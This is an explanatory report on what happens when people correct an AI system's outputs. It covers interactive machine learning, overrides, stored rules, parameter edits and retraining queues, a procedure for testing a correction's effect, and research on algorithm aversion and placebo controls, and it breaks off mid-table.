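# Correcting an AI system's outputs: when human feedback improves decisions and when it misleads

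## What it means to correct an AI system

Correcting an AI system means telling it, through any action, that one of its outputs or the reason behind that output should be different. A doctor who redraws the system's outline of a tumour on a scan is correcting it, and so is a viewer who gives a thumbs-down to a recommended film. Corrections that look alike on screen can have different effects, since some change a single displayed result and others change how the system handles every later case. Judging whether a correction helped takes a little background on how these systems produce their outputs and how people can tell that an output is wrong.

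### Models, training and ground truth

A lender might use an AI tool to screen loan applications. The tool recommends approving or rejecting each application, and a loan officer makes the final decision.

At the centre of the tool is a model, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the set of parameters and structure that a system needs to make predictions. The lender's model takes in facts about the applicant, such as income, debts and years in the current job. Specialists call these input variables features. In one of the simplest kinds of model, each feature x has a weight w, and the model computes a total

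z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

and then squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1. The score is the model's prediction, in this case an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The weights and the starting value b are the parameters. A large neural network has vastly more of them, in many layers, but they do the same job of turning an input into an output.

Training sets the weights automatically. The lender supplies records of past loans, each with a label, meaning the answer for that record, which is either "repaid" or "defaulted". The training program makes predictions for a batch of records, measures how far they are from the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the training of general-purpose models similarly, as repeatedly adjusting weights based on examples.

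Unlike the tool's other numbers, the classification threshold must be chosen by someone at the lender. The tool recommends approval for applicants who score above it. With the threshold at 0.8, the tool recommends rejecting an applicant who scores 0.74. If the lender lowers the threshold to 0.7, the tool recommends approving the same applicant, though the model's weights have not changed.

A system can change without its model changing. For modern neural networks, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that the system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They cite a case from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind the GPT-3.5 model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosure mechanisms,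 which changed the system but may well have left the data embedded in the model.

Calling an output wrong requires a correct answer to compare it with. That answer is the ground truth, regardless of what any person or model recorded. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) separates tasks where later events settle the answer, such as whether a defendant reoffends, from tasks where human judgement defines it, such as whether a review sounds positive. Where human judgement defines the answer, a careful user's correction comes close to being the ground truth. In lending, later events settle the answer, so an officer who changes "reject" to "approve" is making a second prediction, which may be worse than the model's.

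Suppose the lender tries the tool on 100 applications for which the lender knows the right answer, and the tool gets 90 right. Its accuracy is 90%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the ten errors were rejections of applicants who would repay and how many were approvals of applicants who wouldn't. Such test cases are hard to collect in practice, because a lender rarely learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

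It also means little unless the 100 applications are a held-out test set, meaning cases with known answers that neither the training process nor the people giving feedback have used. A model can fit its training records closely and still do badly on new ones. Even a held-out test set can overstate how well a model performs. Researchers usually make one by splitting a single collection of records at random, and Liu and colleagues object that the test cases then resemble the training cases by design. For a harder test, researchers can train a model on older defendants, for example, and test it on younger ones. By the same reasoning, the lender's 90% applies to applicants like those in its records, so the lender should not rely on that figure if it starts lending to students.

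### Interactive machine learning

In the usual way of building a model, the people who know the subject can seldom change the model themselves. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning specialists clustered protein structures for a group of biochemists. The specialists would compute a clustering and present it at a meeting, where the biochemists would complain that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The specialists then adjusted the settings and recomputed the clusters for the next meeting. They found this so laborious that they later wrote algorithms that let people try many clusterings in one sitting.

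The later arrangement is an example of interactive machine learning, in which a person repeatedly sees a model's behaviour, gives feedback, and sees the changed model. Amershi and colleagues describe its updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately after the user's input, only in a particular aspect, and by a small enough amount that no single piece of feedback changes it drastically. Ordinary retraining by specialists, by contrast, comes at the end of a long cycle and changes several things together, and the new version can behave very differently from the old. A user who gave feedback before such a retraining can hardly tell what that feedback did. With small, immediate updates, users can find out what their feedback does by trial and error, even if they know nothing about machine learning.

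The term "interactive machine learning" is about 25 years old. Ware and colleagues (2001), in *Interactive machine learning*, used it for tools that let users build a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) themselves, using their own background knowledge. Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) with introducing the term to human-computer interaction. Later work took up Fails and Olsen's version, a loop of training, viewing and correcting.

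Fails and Olsen built a program called Crayons for designers with no training in image processing who wanted a camera to respond to a hand or a laser dot. The designer paints a few strokes on a photograph, using one colour for skin and another for background. The program trains a classifier on the painted pixels and shows how it classifies the whole picture. Where the classification is wrong, the designer paints again. In a companion paper, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen limited each round of training to one to three seconds, because a wait of minutes would disrupt this cycle of painting and checking. Neural networks trained too slowly on the computers of the day, so they chose decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. They also simplified how the program picks those tests, giving up some quality for speed, because they reasoned that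 designers could see and correct errors immediately.

Five briefly trained users tried it on four problems. All of them reached 98% agreement with a careful hand-labelling of the pixels in well under ten minutes. Finding skin took 5 minutes 20 seconds on average, and finding a laser spot took 39 seconds. Users who painted a little and checked often finished sooner than those who painted a lot between rounds. The same kind of job had taken programmers weeks or months. But the hand-labelled pictures were the ones the users had been painting on, so the result shows how quickly a person can fit a classifier to the pictures in front of them and is weak evidence about new pictures. Fails and Olsen said they wanted a classifier that reflected the designer's intent as shown in concrete examples, and they did not require it to predict that intent in new situations.

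A slower update can be better than a faster one. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of systems that learn to outline objects in images, revisits an experiment in which ten Crayons users worked with two training algorithms. Using the algorithm that fitted faster, they took about ten and a half minutes to reach 97.5% agreement. The other algorithm generalised better, and they needed only three to four minutes with it, even though each round took longer.

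One side effect of the tight loop, noticed early, was skewed training data. Most Crayons users said they looked for places where the classifier went wrong, and they painted there. Olsen, in a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, noted that a user in the loop changes the distribution of the training data. The examples come from wherever the user happened to look, so they are no longer a fair sample of the cases the model will be used on.

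Correcting an AI system can also change the user. Amershi and colleagues describe the Wekinator, a system that lets musicians train a neural network to turn gestures into sounds. Students who used it learned to give clearer examples, and some of them lowered or shifted their goals to suit what the model could do. A professional cellist discovered, while trying to train it, that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. Users may therefore end a session satisfied because the model improved, because they became more practised, or because they now want something else. Amershi and colleagues conclude that nobody can study these systems apart from the people using them.

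*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) draws on this tradition for a method of refining a language model's behaviour, in which people revise the model's instructions and add to a set of test cases as they go.

### How often people can adjust an AI's output

In most research on AI-assisted decisions, the human has much less to do. For *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for experiments, published between 2013 and June 2023, in which people made complete decisions with an AI's help on a screen. They kept 105 articles from 3,770 search results. Some experiments compared several ways of working with the AI, so the review covers 131 sequences of interaction. Gomez and colleagues identified seven patterns in these sequences, sometimes more than one per sequence.

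| Pattern | What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The person sees the case and the AI's answer together, then decides | 67 |
| AI-follow assistance | The person makes a first judgement, then sees the AI's answer | 28 |
| Request-driven AI assistance | The person must ask for the AI's answer or for supporting information | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI supplies related information, such as a risk level, and no direct answer | 16 |
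| User-guided interactive adjustments | The person modifies the AI's outcome space | 9 |
| Delegation | The person or the AI hands the decision to the other | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogic engagement | The AI asks for information step by step, then gives an answer | 6 |

Only the fifth row describes correction in any strong sense, and it accounts for nine of the 131 sequences, or about 7%. In the two most common patterns, a person can disregard the AI's answer but cannot change it.

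An AI system's "outcome space" can be defined as the outputs it can give in a case, together with how it ranks or scores them. Gomez and colleagues use the term but do not define it formally. For one loan applicant, a lender's tool can output "approve" or "reject". It gives the applicant a score of 0.74, below the 0.8 threshold, so it ranks "reject" first. The loan officer notices that someone entered the applicant's monthly income as 2,400 when the payslip shows 4,200. After the officer fixes the entry, the tool recomputes the score as 0.86 and ranks "approve" first. This correction changes the outcome space for this applicant but not the model.

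In five of the nine cases, people changed the inputs and the system computed a new output, usually so that they could explore how it behaved. In one of these, an experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants could alter a defendant's details and watch the prediction of reoffending change. They were more likely to find the AI's help useful when they had this feature, but Liu and colleagues did not find that participants' decisions improved.

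In the other four cases, the researchers treated the user's action as feedback for improving the model later, and it did not directly produce a new output. In one of them, people labelled short texts by the writer's intention after seeing the model's guess. Such labels can reveal the model's mistakes and provide material for retraining. Users of either kind of tool might reasonably say they had "corrected the AI", though the first kind of correction affects only the current output and the second leaves that output unchanged.

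The nine experiments are a poor guide to how many products accept corrections, since recommendation services had been taking them from the public for years. The review also stops in mid-2023, so it misses nearly all research on chatbots. In 39 of the 105 articles, the AI was simulated or secretly operated by a person, so there was no model to improve. Still, the scarcity does not seem to be due to how one review searched. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field with different criteria and also found only a handful of studies that let users modify how the AI works, most notably in interactive machine learning.

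The evidence is even thinner for lenders. The review by Gomez and colleagues included 15 decision tasks from finance and business, none of which involved user-guided adjustments. Much of what can be said about correcting a lending tool therefore has to be inferred from medicine, criminal justice, content moderation and image labelling.

### Two questions about any correction

Someone deciding whether to make a correction, or whether to build a tool that accepts one, has to judge whether it improves the current decision and whether it improves later ones.

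A correction can improve a decision without improving the AI system. Suppose a lender's tool recommends rejecting a fruit picker who earned nothing over the winter. The loan officer has seen a signed contract for the spring and approves the loan, and the picker repays it. If the tool keeps no record of the correction, it will also recommend rejecting the next fruit picker with a contract. Retraining the model on the officer's approvals could be worse than no change, because the model has no feature for contracts. It may learn that a winter without income is harmless and recommend loans to people with no work lined up. A correction can also improve the system when it comes too late to change the decision. If an officer discovers an error after the applicant has gone to another bank, the corrected record can still make the next version of the model better.

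Each question needs its own evidence. To answer the first, the lender has to compare the corrected decision with the ground truth in that case. To answer the second, it has to compare the model before and after the change on a held-out test set. Sporring makes the same distinction for image outlining, where a single mark by the user may repair the current outline, train the model for later images, or do both, and success at one does not establish success at the other. One system in Sporring's review, BIFSeg, adjusts its parameters to the current scan. Given the same scribbles from the same users, it scored 87.5% on a standard measure of overlap with the true tumour core, against 85.9% for an older method. The experiment did not test whether any of this gain carried over to the next patient.

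RootPainter, another system in the review, trains a reusable model while people correct its output, and its developers did test it on later cases. Two annotators each spent equal time correcting the model's outlines and labelling images in full without its help. On held-out images, measurements from the models trained on corrections tracked the true values slightly better (an R² of 0.80 against 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match). But the difference was not statistically significant, and the annotators had always done the correcting first. It is still unclear whether their corrections taught the model more than full labelling would have.

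## Finding out what a correction changes

A lender that wants to know whether a loan officer's corrections improved later decisions must first establish that the corrections could have affected those decisions. This is hard to tell from the screen, because clicking "approve" may move a coloured dot, release a loan or add an example to the training data for next year's model.

In *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024) separate exchanges in which users only receive or request explanations, so that the AI's behaviour stays the same, from "control" exchanges, in which users' feedback adjusts the model until it behaves as they want. This distinction works for explanations but leaves out many corrections. When the loan officer fixed a mistyped income, the recommendation changed from "reject" to "approve" although nobody had adjusted the model. A manager who sets the tool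 to refer all seasonal workers to a human changes what happens in every later seasonal case, also without adjusting the model.

### Six possible effects

The smallest change a correction can make is to the display alone. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google program for probing models, which can show each case as a dot. Users can colour, group and rearrange the dots by any feature, or by whether the model got the case right. Regrouping loan applicants may help an analyst notice a problem, but it changes neither the decision taken nor how the tool treats later cases.

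A correction can also change the recorded decision. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust describe a game in which a robot sets the difficulty for a player, while a remote supervisor watches and can change the robot's choice. The player then faces the level the supervisor picked. The robot also learns from the supervisor's changes. If it didn't, each change would be an override, in which a person replaces the system's output in one case without changing the model.

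The tool may instead recompute its output from altered inputs. In the What-If Tool, a user can edit one person's details, such as capital gains, and run the model again. The prediction for that person may flip, but predictions for other people stay the same.

A correction can also affect later cases if the tool saves it as a stored instruction, which is a rule, preference or memory held outside the model's parameters. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) built an "interactive overlay" that keeps users' rules in a table separate from the model and checks the table for each new case. A chatbot's memory of its user's preferences is also a stored instruction.

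A correction may instead be saved as data for a possible retraining, and it doesn't change the model until that retraining runs. Sporring describes Cellpose 2.0, a program that outlines cells in microscope images. It saves each outline a person corrects and retrains on the accumulated outlines before moving to the next image.

Finally, a correction may change the model's parameters, which is a model update. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a pipeline that uses programmers' interactions with the company's coding model to train it, producing a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, every five hours.

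An override changes the decision an applicant receives and a cosmetic edit does not, though people tend to group the two because the model learns nothing from either. Suppose loan officers override the lender's model in five of 100 cases, correcting four of its ten errors and reversing one correct recommendation. The lender now makes 93 correct decisions, while the model is still right in 90 cases. If the officers had instead corrected one error and reversed four correct recommendations, the lender would make 87 correct decisions. An auditor who tested only the model would find no difference between the two scenarios, though in each of them five applicants received a different answer from the one the model recommended.

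### Sliders and clicks

A what-if slider can have several of these effects, depending on what the tool does with the new value. When an officer raises an applicant's income on the slider out of curiosity, the tool recomputes the score for a hypothetical applicant. If the tool also saves the new value, the officer has changed the real application and perhaps its outcome.

Threshold sliders are more easily misunderstood. The What-If Tool lets users move the classification threshold, for instance to give different groups equal shares of approvals, and shows the results for the cases they have loaded. This changes nothing outside the analysis, but a new threshold in the lender's live settings would apply to every later applicant, and so would work as a stored instruction.

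A radiologist can improve a system's outline of a tumour by clicking on a spot it wrongly left out. In *UniPro* (2026), the system combines the click with the features it has extracted from the image and draws a new outline, without altering the main parts of the network. The click is only an extra input, so the same model processes the next patient's scan.

A system can change its parameters for one case without keeping the change, as BIFSeg does when it adapts to the current scan. MultiverSeg, also in Sporring's review, carries corrections forward without changing its weights, by using finished outlines as reference examples for later images. *You Point, I Learn* (2025) updates its weights after the user finishes correcting each image, and the update affects later images. In *MEOW* (2026), the system can learn from a finished outline but doesn't have to, and it can later unlearn one that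 is no longer needed. Sporring recommends recording separately the prompts a tool is holding, its adaptation to the current image, and its training for reuse.

The tool that does better during correction may even do worse afterwards. In one experiment from the review, five people outlined organoids (small lab-grown tissues) using CellPose and a fine-tuned version of Segment Anything for Microscopy, taking about 0.7 seconds per object with either. Their outlines were somewhat more accurate with CellPose, at 0.76 against 0.72. On separate test images, however, CellPose scored 0.42 and the fine-tuned tool scored 0.51.

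### A rule layer that leaves the model alone

Daly and colleagues designed their overlay for a problem that lenders know well. A lender has been approving applicants over 30 who earn more than 50,000 and hold a master's degree, and it now lowers the age limit to 26. Its model, trained on the old decisions, may go on rejecting people aged 27 to 30. Relabelling old records takes a lot of work, and waiting for new ones takes time. The overlay acts at once:

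1. The model makes a prediction for an application, and a separate program, the explainer, supplies an if-then rule that approximates the model's reason.
2. The user edits the rule, here changing "age over 30" to "age over 26". The overlay stores the old rule, the new rule and a transformation that it infers from the difference between them.
3. A 28-year-old with the right income and degree applies, and the model's answer is "reject". The overlay finds that this applicant satisfies the new rule but not the old one, and that the new rule calls for "approve".
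4. The overlay makes a copy of the application with the age moved just past the old limit, to 31, and runs the model on the copy.
5. If the model approves the copy, the overlay returns "approve", together with the user's rule and a description of what it altered.

The second run tests whether age was the obstacle. Suppose the applicant also has heavy debts, and the model rejects the 31-year-old version too. If the lender treats the rule as a "soft constraint", that rejection stands. If the lender treats it as a "hard constraint", as it might for a legal requirement, the overlay returns the user's answer whatever the model predicts. Neither setting changes the model's parameters, but the edit can alter the decision for every later applicant whom the two rules treat differently.

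Instead of testing with people, Daly and colleagues simulated the user with rules learned from all the data, including the test cases, so their results show what well-informed corrections could do. On four public datasets, soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings. Hard constraints did better on tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules decide who has won. Soft constraints did badly when the model had seen only 2% of the data, because querying a poor model a second time doesn't help much. Hard constraints did well even then, and soon overtook a model that was repeatedly retrained on newly labelled cases.

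Stored rules also pile up, and Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped design the overlay, warn in *FROTE* that a model with many such patches may become too complex to maintain. They instead turn the rules into synthetic training examples and retrain the model. They compared the methods using a simple model on a breast-cancer dataset, with a score that combined agreement with the rules and performance on other cases. The score rose by 0.030 with retraining, but fell by 0.008 with soft constraints and by 0.237 with hard ones. The rules were random alterations of ones extracted from a model, and many clashed with what the model had learned. The overlay seems best suited to small shifts in a known boundary, such as an age limit.

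### Editing the parameters directly

Some models are simple enough for an expert to edit by hand. The lender's model gives each feature a single weight. A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each feature a curve instead:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

A curve can rise, level off and fall again. Because the model only adds the curves together, an expert can change one without affecting the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that draws each curve and lets the user flatten, smooth or raise part of it. The curves are the model's parameters, so each edit updates the model without retraining.

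The team worked with a physician to edit a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. For patients over 100, the predicted risk dropped to about the level for people 30 years younger. The data included few such patients, and physicians feared that a hospital using the model would deny these patients care. The team set their risk equal to that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy on 5,000 sample records fell by 0.0004, or two patients. Both were among the 28 patients the edit affected, and both had survived, but the edited model predicted they would die. So a change that barely affects overall accuracy can alter the prediction for one in 14 of the people it concerns. The Feature Panel, which displays who is affected, also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The sample came from the training records, not a held-out test set.

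GAM Changer saves a snapshot with every edit, and users can undo any of them. It edits a copy of the model, which affects nobody until someone deploys it.

When a model is easy to edit, people can also easily build their own preferences into it. Seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of them thought the pattern made sense, since such applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, and one explained that lenders do not want to punish people for having no debt. That may be a sound policy, but it does not show that the original predictions were wrong.

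Researchers can make small, targeted changes to a large language model's weights. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, used such edits to fit models to one user's preferences. For a user who likes hiking, they tested an edited model with a direct question about the user's hobby, a rephrased version, an indirect question such as what to do at the weekend, and a request for product recommendations. ROME, a method that edits a single layer, did well on direct questions but failed to generalise to the others, which a tester who asked only the direct question would have missed.

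They also compared edits with prompting, in which the user states the preference at the start of a conversation. After several turns of unrelated talk, the prompted models took the preference into account less often, and by the eighth turn they did so in under 20% of answers. The edited models kept a high rate through all ten turns. The edits hardly affected unrelated abilities. After ROME edits, for example, one model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 62.0% to 61.5%.

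Edits can still affect other answers in unexpected ways. Huang, Chen and Yen (2026), in *PERSONAEDIT*, edited a language model to answer opinion surveys as particular respondents had. For ten respondents, they made 120 edits on a single topic and then measured accuracy on other questions.

| Questions | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | Range across respondents | Respondents with better / worse / unchanged accuracy |
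|---|---|---|---|
| The edited questions | +49.6 | +30.8 to +61.7 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| Other questions on the same topic | +1.6 | −11.8 to +22.6 | 3 / 4 / 3 |
| Questions on other topics | +3.5 | −1.3 to +7.8 | 9 / 1 / 0 |

The edits worked on the cases the researchers targeted. Whether they helped on nearby questions was close to random, but they helped more consistently on topics that looked unrelated. A tester therefore can't assume that a correction's effect fades steadily as cases become less similar.

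A model's behaviour may not show whether a parameter has changed. In the main experiment, with 30 respondents, editing the model raised its accuracy from 33.4% to 44.7%. The unedited model did almost as well, reaching 44.6%, when its prompt included the respondent's demographic details and three relevant past answers.

### Corrections that wait for a retraining

A queued correction has no effect until someone retrains the model and deploys the new version. At Cursor's pace that could take hours, but elsewhere the correction may never be used. Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A publisher that has been collecting examples of bad scores in the hope of a better version will never see them used there.

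The same can happen on a small scale when a vendor drops a product, a retraining budget runs out or nobody connects the feedback form to the training data. The user sees the same "thank you for your feedback" in every case, so it is worth asking the vendor when it last retrained the system on customers' corrections and which corrections it left out.

### A test procedure

Anyone with two accounts and some invented cases can narrow down what a correction does. If the lender has a test copy of its tool, it should use that copy so that no real applicant gets a decision from the experiment and no invented case ends up in the training data.

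1. Prepare the cases. For the fruit picker with a spring contract, these would be the picker's own application, several near variants (a different fruit, a slightly lower income, a ski instructor with no summer work) and some unrelated applications. Run all of them from both accounts and note the outputs, the date and the model version.
2. Submit the correction from the first account. Check the decision in the lender's records, and in the letter to the applicant, as well as on the screen.
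3. Start a fresh session and enter the same case under a new application number. With the old number, the tool might simply retrieve the stored decision.
4. Run the near variants, then the unrelated cases.
5. Repeat the runs from the second account, where nobody has submitted a correction.
6. Repeat everything after a day, after a month and after each new version of the model. If the vendor lets customers withdraw a correction, withdraw it and see whether the old outputs return.
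7. Where both are available, run the old and new versions on the same held-out test set.

For the last step, the What-If Tool can plot each case by its scores from two models. Wexler and colleagues did this with 500 census records and two models that predict income. People with similar scores from both models lie near the diagonal, and those far from it are the ones to examine.

Random variation can ruin the comparison. The lender's simple model should give the same score whenever it gets the same inputs, so one run per case is enough. A language model may answer the same case differently each time. Suppose one recommends approval in three of 20 runs before a correction and in six of 20 after it. If the correction had done nothing, a gap at least that large would still appear about 45% of the time. Chance alone would very rarely produce a rise from three to 17.

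Vendors also change models for reasons unrelated to the tester. In a report carried by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers used Perspective to score GPT-3's responses to toxic prompts. The toxicity score had been 0.75 when the benchmark came out and was 0.62 when they checked, only because Perspective's version had changed. A user who had submitted a correction in between might well have thought it caused the drop. The second account matters because a change that also appears there either came through something the accounts share or has nothing to do with the correction.

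The table assumes that the tester has run each case often enough to rule out chance.

| Result | Likely effect | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The screen changes, but the records and the re-entered case do not | Cosmetic edit | Whether the correction is waiting for a retraining |
| The record changes, but the re-entered case gets the old output | Override | Whether the correction is waiting for a retraining |
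| The output changes with an edited input and returns when the tester restores it | Recomputed output | Whether the tool also keeps the edit as training data |
| The re-entered case changes at once, but near variants do not | Narrow stored instruction or narrow parameter edit | Which of the two it is |
| The case and its variants change at once, on the first account only | Stored instruction or parameter edit for one user | Which of the two it is |
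| The case and its variants change at once on both accounts, with no new version announced | Shared stored instruction or setting | Whether the vendor updated the model without saying so |
| Nothing changes until a new version arrives, and then both accounts change | Model update | Whether this correction caused the change |
| Unrelated cases change as well | Side effect of an edit, or an unrelated update | Which of the two it is, if both accounts change |
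| Nothing changes during the test | Cosmetic edit, unused queue or placebo control (a setting that does not do what it says) | Whether a small or later effect exists |

The last result is the easiest to misread, because in a system that learns from thousands of users, one person's correction may change the parameters too little for 20 runs to detect. Submitting many similar corrections makes an effect easier to find, but the test then measures their combined effect.

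Only the vendor can settle some of the remaining doubts, and only if it has kept the right records. Sporring proposes logging the exact checkpoint behind each display, because a system that trains in the background may still be showing output from an older model when the user makes the next correction. To prove that a particular correction changed the model, the vendor would have to train one version with it and one without, then compare them on the same cases. If training involves chance, the vendor would also need to repeat it several times for each version, because two runs on identical data can produce different models.

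## How having a control changes trust and use

Few users will ever run such a comparison. They judge a control by how they feel about the tool once the control is available, and vendors that survey their customers rely on the same impressions. But a control can change how willing people are to use a tool, how satisfied they are with it and how accurate they think it is, without changing the tool itself. In some experiments, people thought better of a model because they could adjust it, while in others, people who corrected a system trusted it less, whether or not it improved.

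### Willingness to use an imperfect model

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described a tendency they called algorithm aversion. People who had watched a model make mistakes were reluctant to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would be less reluctant to use a statistical model if they had some control over its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, giving them nine facts about each student and up to $5 for accuracy. They also offered participants a model and told them its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model for all 20 forecasts or rely on their own judgement. The groups differed in how far they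 could change the model's forecasts if they chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the researchers permitted even smaller changes.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the first experiment with 280 people and a different task, predicting hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. Rentals averaged 190 bikes an hour, and the model's predictions were off by about 80.

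| Experiment | What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test ranks, laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| Test ranks, laboratory | Replace up to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Test ranks, laboratory | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Test ranks, online | Nothing | 47% |
| Test ranks, online | Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Test ranks, online | Move each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
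| Test ranks, online | Move each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Bike rentals, online | Nothing | 51% |
| Bike rentals, online | Move each by up to 50 bikes | 74% |

Having some control mattered far more than how much. People who could change the model's forecasts by at most two percentiles chose the model about as often as people who could change them by ten, although two percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. Those with the two-percentile limit changed forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar effect with forecasts made by another person, which 21% of people accepted when they couldn't adjust them and 41% accepted when they could adjust them slightly.

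### More use, and sometimes fewer errors

People who could adjust the model's predictions also made smaller errors. In the bike experiment, those who couldn't change them were off by 128.3 bikes on average, including those who had turned the model down. The average error was 109.5 bikes for people who could change predictions by up to 50 bikes, and 100.0 for people who saw every prediction and could change it by any amount. All three groups would have done better on average by copying the model.

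So the control helped by getting more people to use the model, and it could do so even if their adjustments made the forecasts worse. A lender can work out when that trade is worth making. Suppose its tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, loan officers are right in 80 on their own, and a share u of the officers use the tool. The number of correct decisions per 100 is then

80 + 10u

If 32% of officers use the tool, the lender makes 83.2 correct decisions per 100. Suppose that letting officers make small changes raises use to 76% but lowers accuracy when they use the tool from 90% to 88%. The lender then makes 80 + 8 × 0.76, or about 86.1, correct decisions per 100. Allowing changes improves the total as long as accuracy with the tool stays above about 84.2%. But if the lender could require everyone to follow the tool, allowing changes would lower the total from 90 to 88. The argument for this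 control therefore depends on people being free to ignore the tool. It also assumes that their changes do harm on average, which is not true of every task.

Greater use doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. In an earlier draft of their paper, Dietvorst and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Letting people replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts raised the share who chose to use the model from 47% to 77%. But people given this option made errors about as large as those of people who could change nothing, partly because their replacements were far from the model's forecasts.

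Satisfaction is an even worse guide to accuracy. In a third experiment on test ranks, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to one of three methods for their first ten forecasts: accepting the model's forecasts, adjusting them by up to ten percentiles, or adjusting them freely. People who had to accept the model's forecasts were the least satisfied, but their errors were no larger than those of the limited adjusters and significantly smaller than those of the free adjusters.

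People who could make only limited adjustments to the model's forecasts were about as happy with their method as those who could adjust freely. Participants then chose their own method for the next ten forecasts. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for limited adjusters, 18.2 for people who used the model alone, 20.3 for free adjusters and 24.5 for people who relied on themselves. Different kinds of people may have chosen different methods, so the method may not explain all of these gaps. But free adjusters moved further from the model's forecasts, which explained their larger errors.

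The first round also changed what people thought of the model. Of those who had been able to adjust it, 30% chose to use it without changes in the second round, compared with 12% of those who had not. But the people who had simply accepted the model's forecasts had made none of their own, so they never found out how poor theirs would have been. The difference alone therefore does not show that control builds trust.

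### Seeing how a model works, or helping to build it

Bohlen and colleagues tested whether an explanation could substitute for a control. They showed half their participants the model's curves for temperature, time of day and the other features, the same kind of curves that experts edit in GAM Changer. Among people who had a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. Average errors were 108.8 bikes with the curves and 115.9 without them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

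A small benefit is still possible. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed almost 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect of this size on errors. They also showed participants the curves before participants knew they would have to choose, and did not measure whether anyone studied the curves.

Users can also be given a say in how the model is made. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) call this process control, and call the ability to change or appeal a model's predictions outcome control. Letting people choose the training algorithm made them less averse to the model, but letting them change the input factors did not. Combining process and outcome control worked no better than either alone. The experiment also tried to replicate the earlier work on outcome control. Cheng and Chouldechova say the replication only partly confirmed that work and ran into reproducibility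 problems. The effect of outcome control is therefore less certain than the large gaps in the table suggest, although the bike experiment later found it again.

If this result held in lending, a lender could make loan officers more willing to accept an AI system by letting them choose its algorithm, but not by letting them choose which facts it considers. That would be odd, because most loan officers know much more about which facts matter in an application than about how to choose an algorithm.

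In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to use it. A vendor could therefore attract users just by saying that its product "learns from your corrections", even if the product discards every correction.

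### Controls that do nothing

Placebo controls, which do not perform their stated function, also exist outside software. Examples include some buttons at pedestrian crossings and some buttons for closing lift doors.

Social media feeds are a good place to study user controls because users can rarely tell what a feed would have shown them otherwise. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people an experimental feed with some control settings that worked and some that behaved randomly. In interviews and an online study, people were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. A "popularity" slider that only shuffled the posts raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with having no setting.

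People also often blamed themselves when a control didn't do what they expected, whether the control worked or was random. A vendor therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as a sign that its control works.

A bigger experiment did not reproduce the large effect on satisfaction. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) ran it with Vaccaro and others from the original team, and reported it in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They recruited from a panel that samples the whole US adult population and kept 762 people after removing careless responses. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by number of likes, and some had an identical-looking slider that showed a random seventh of the feed. Others had a button that swapped the first two threads, or no setting at all.

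Average satisfaction hardly differed between the groups. The largest gap, about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, was between two groups without the placebo slider. Even the working slider made almost no difference, so no one could have told from the satisfaction ratings which slider was real.

Hsu and colleagues had designed the groups to separate four reasons why a placebo control might please people.

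| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
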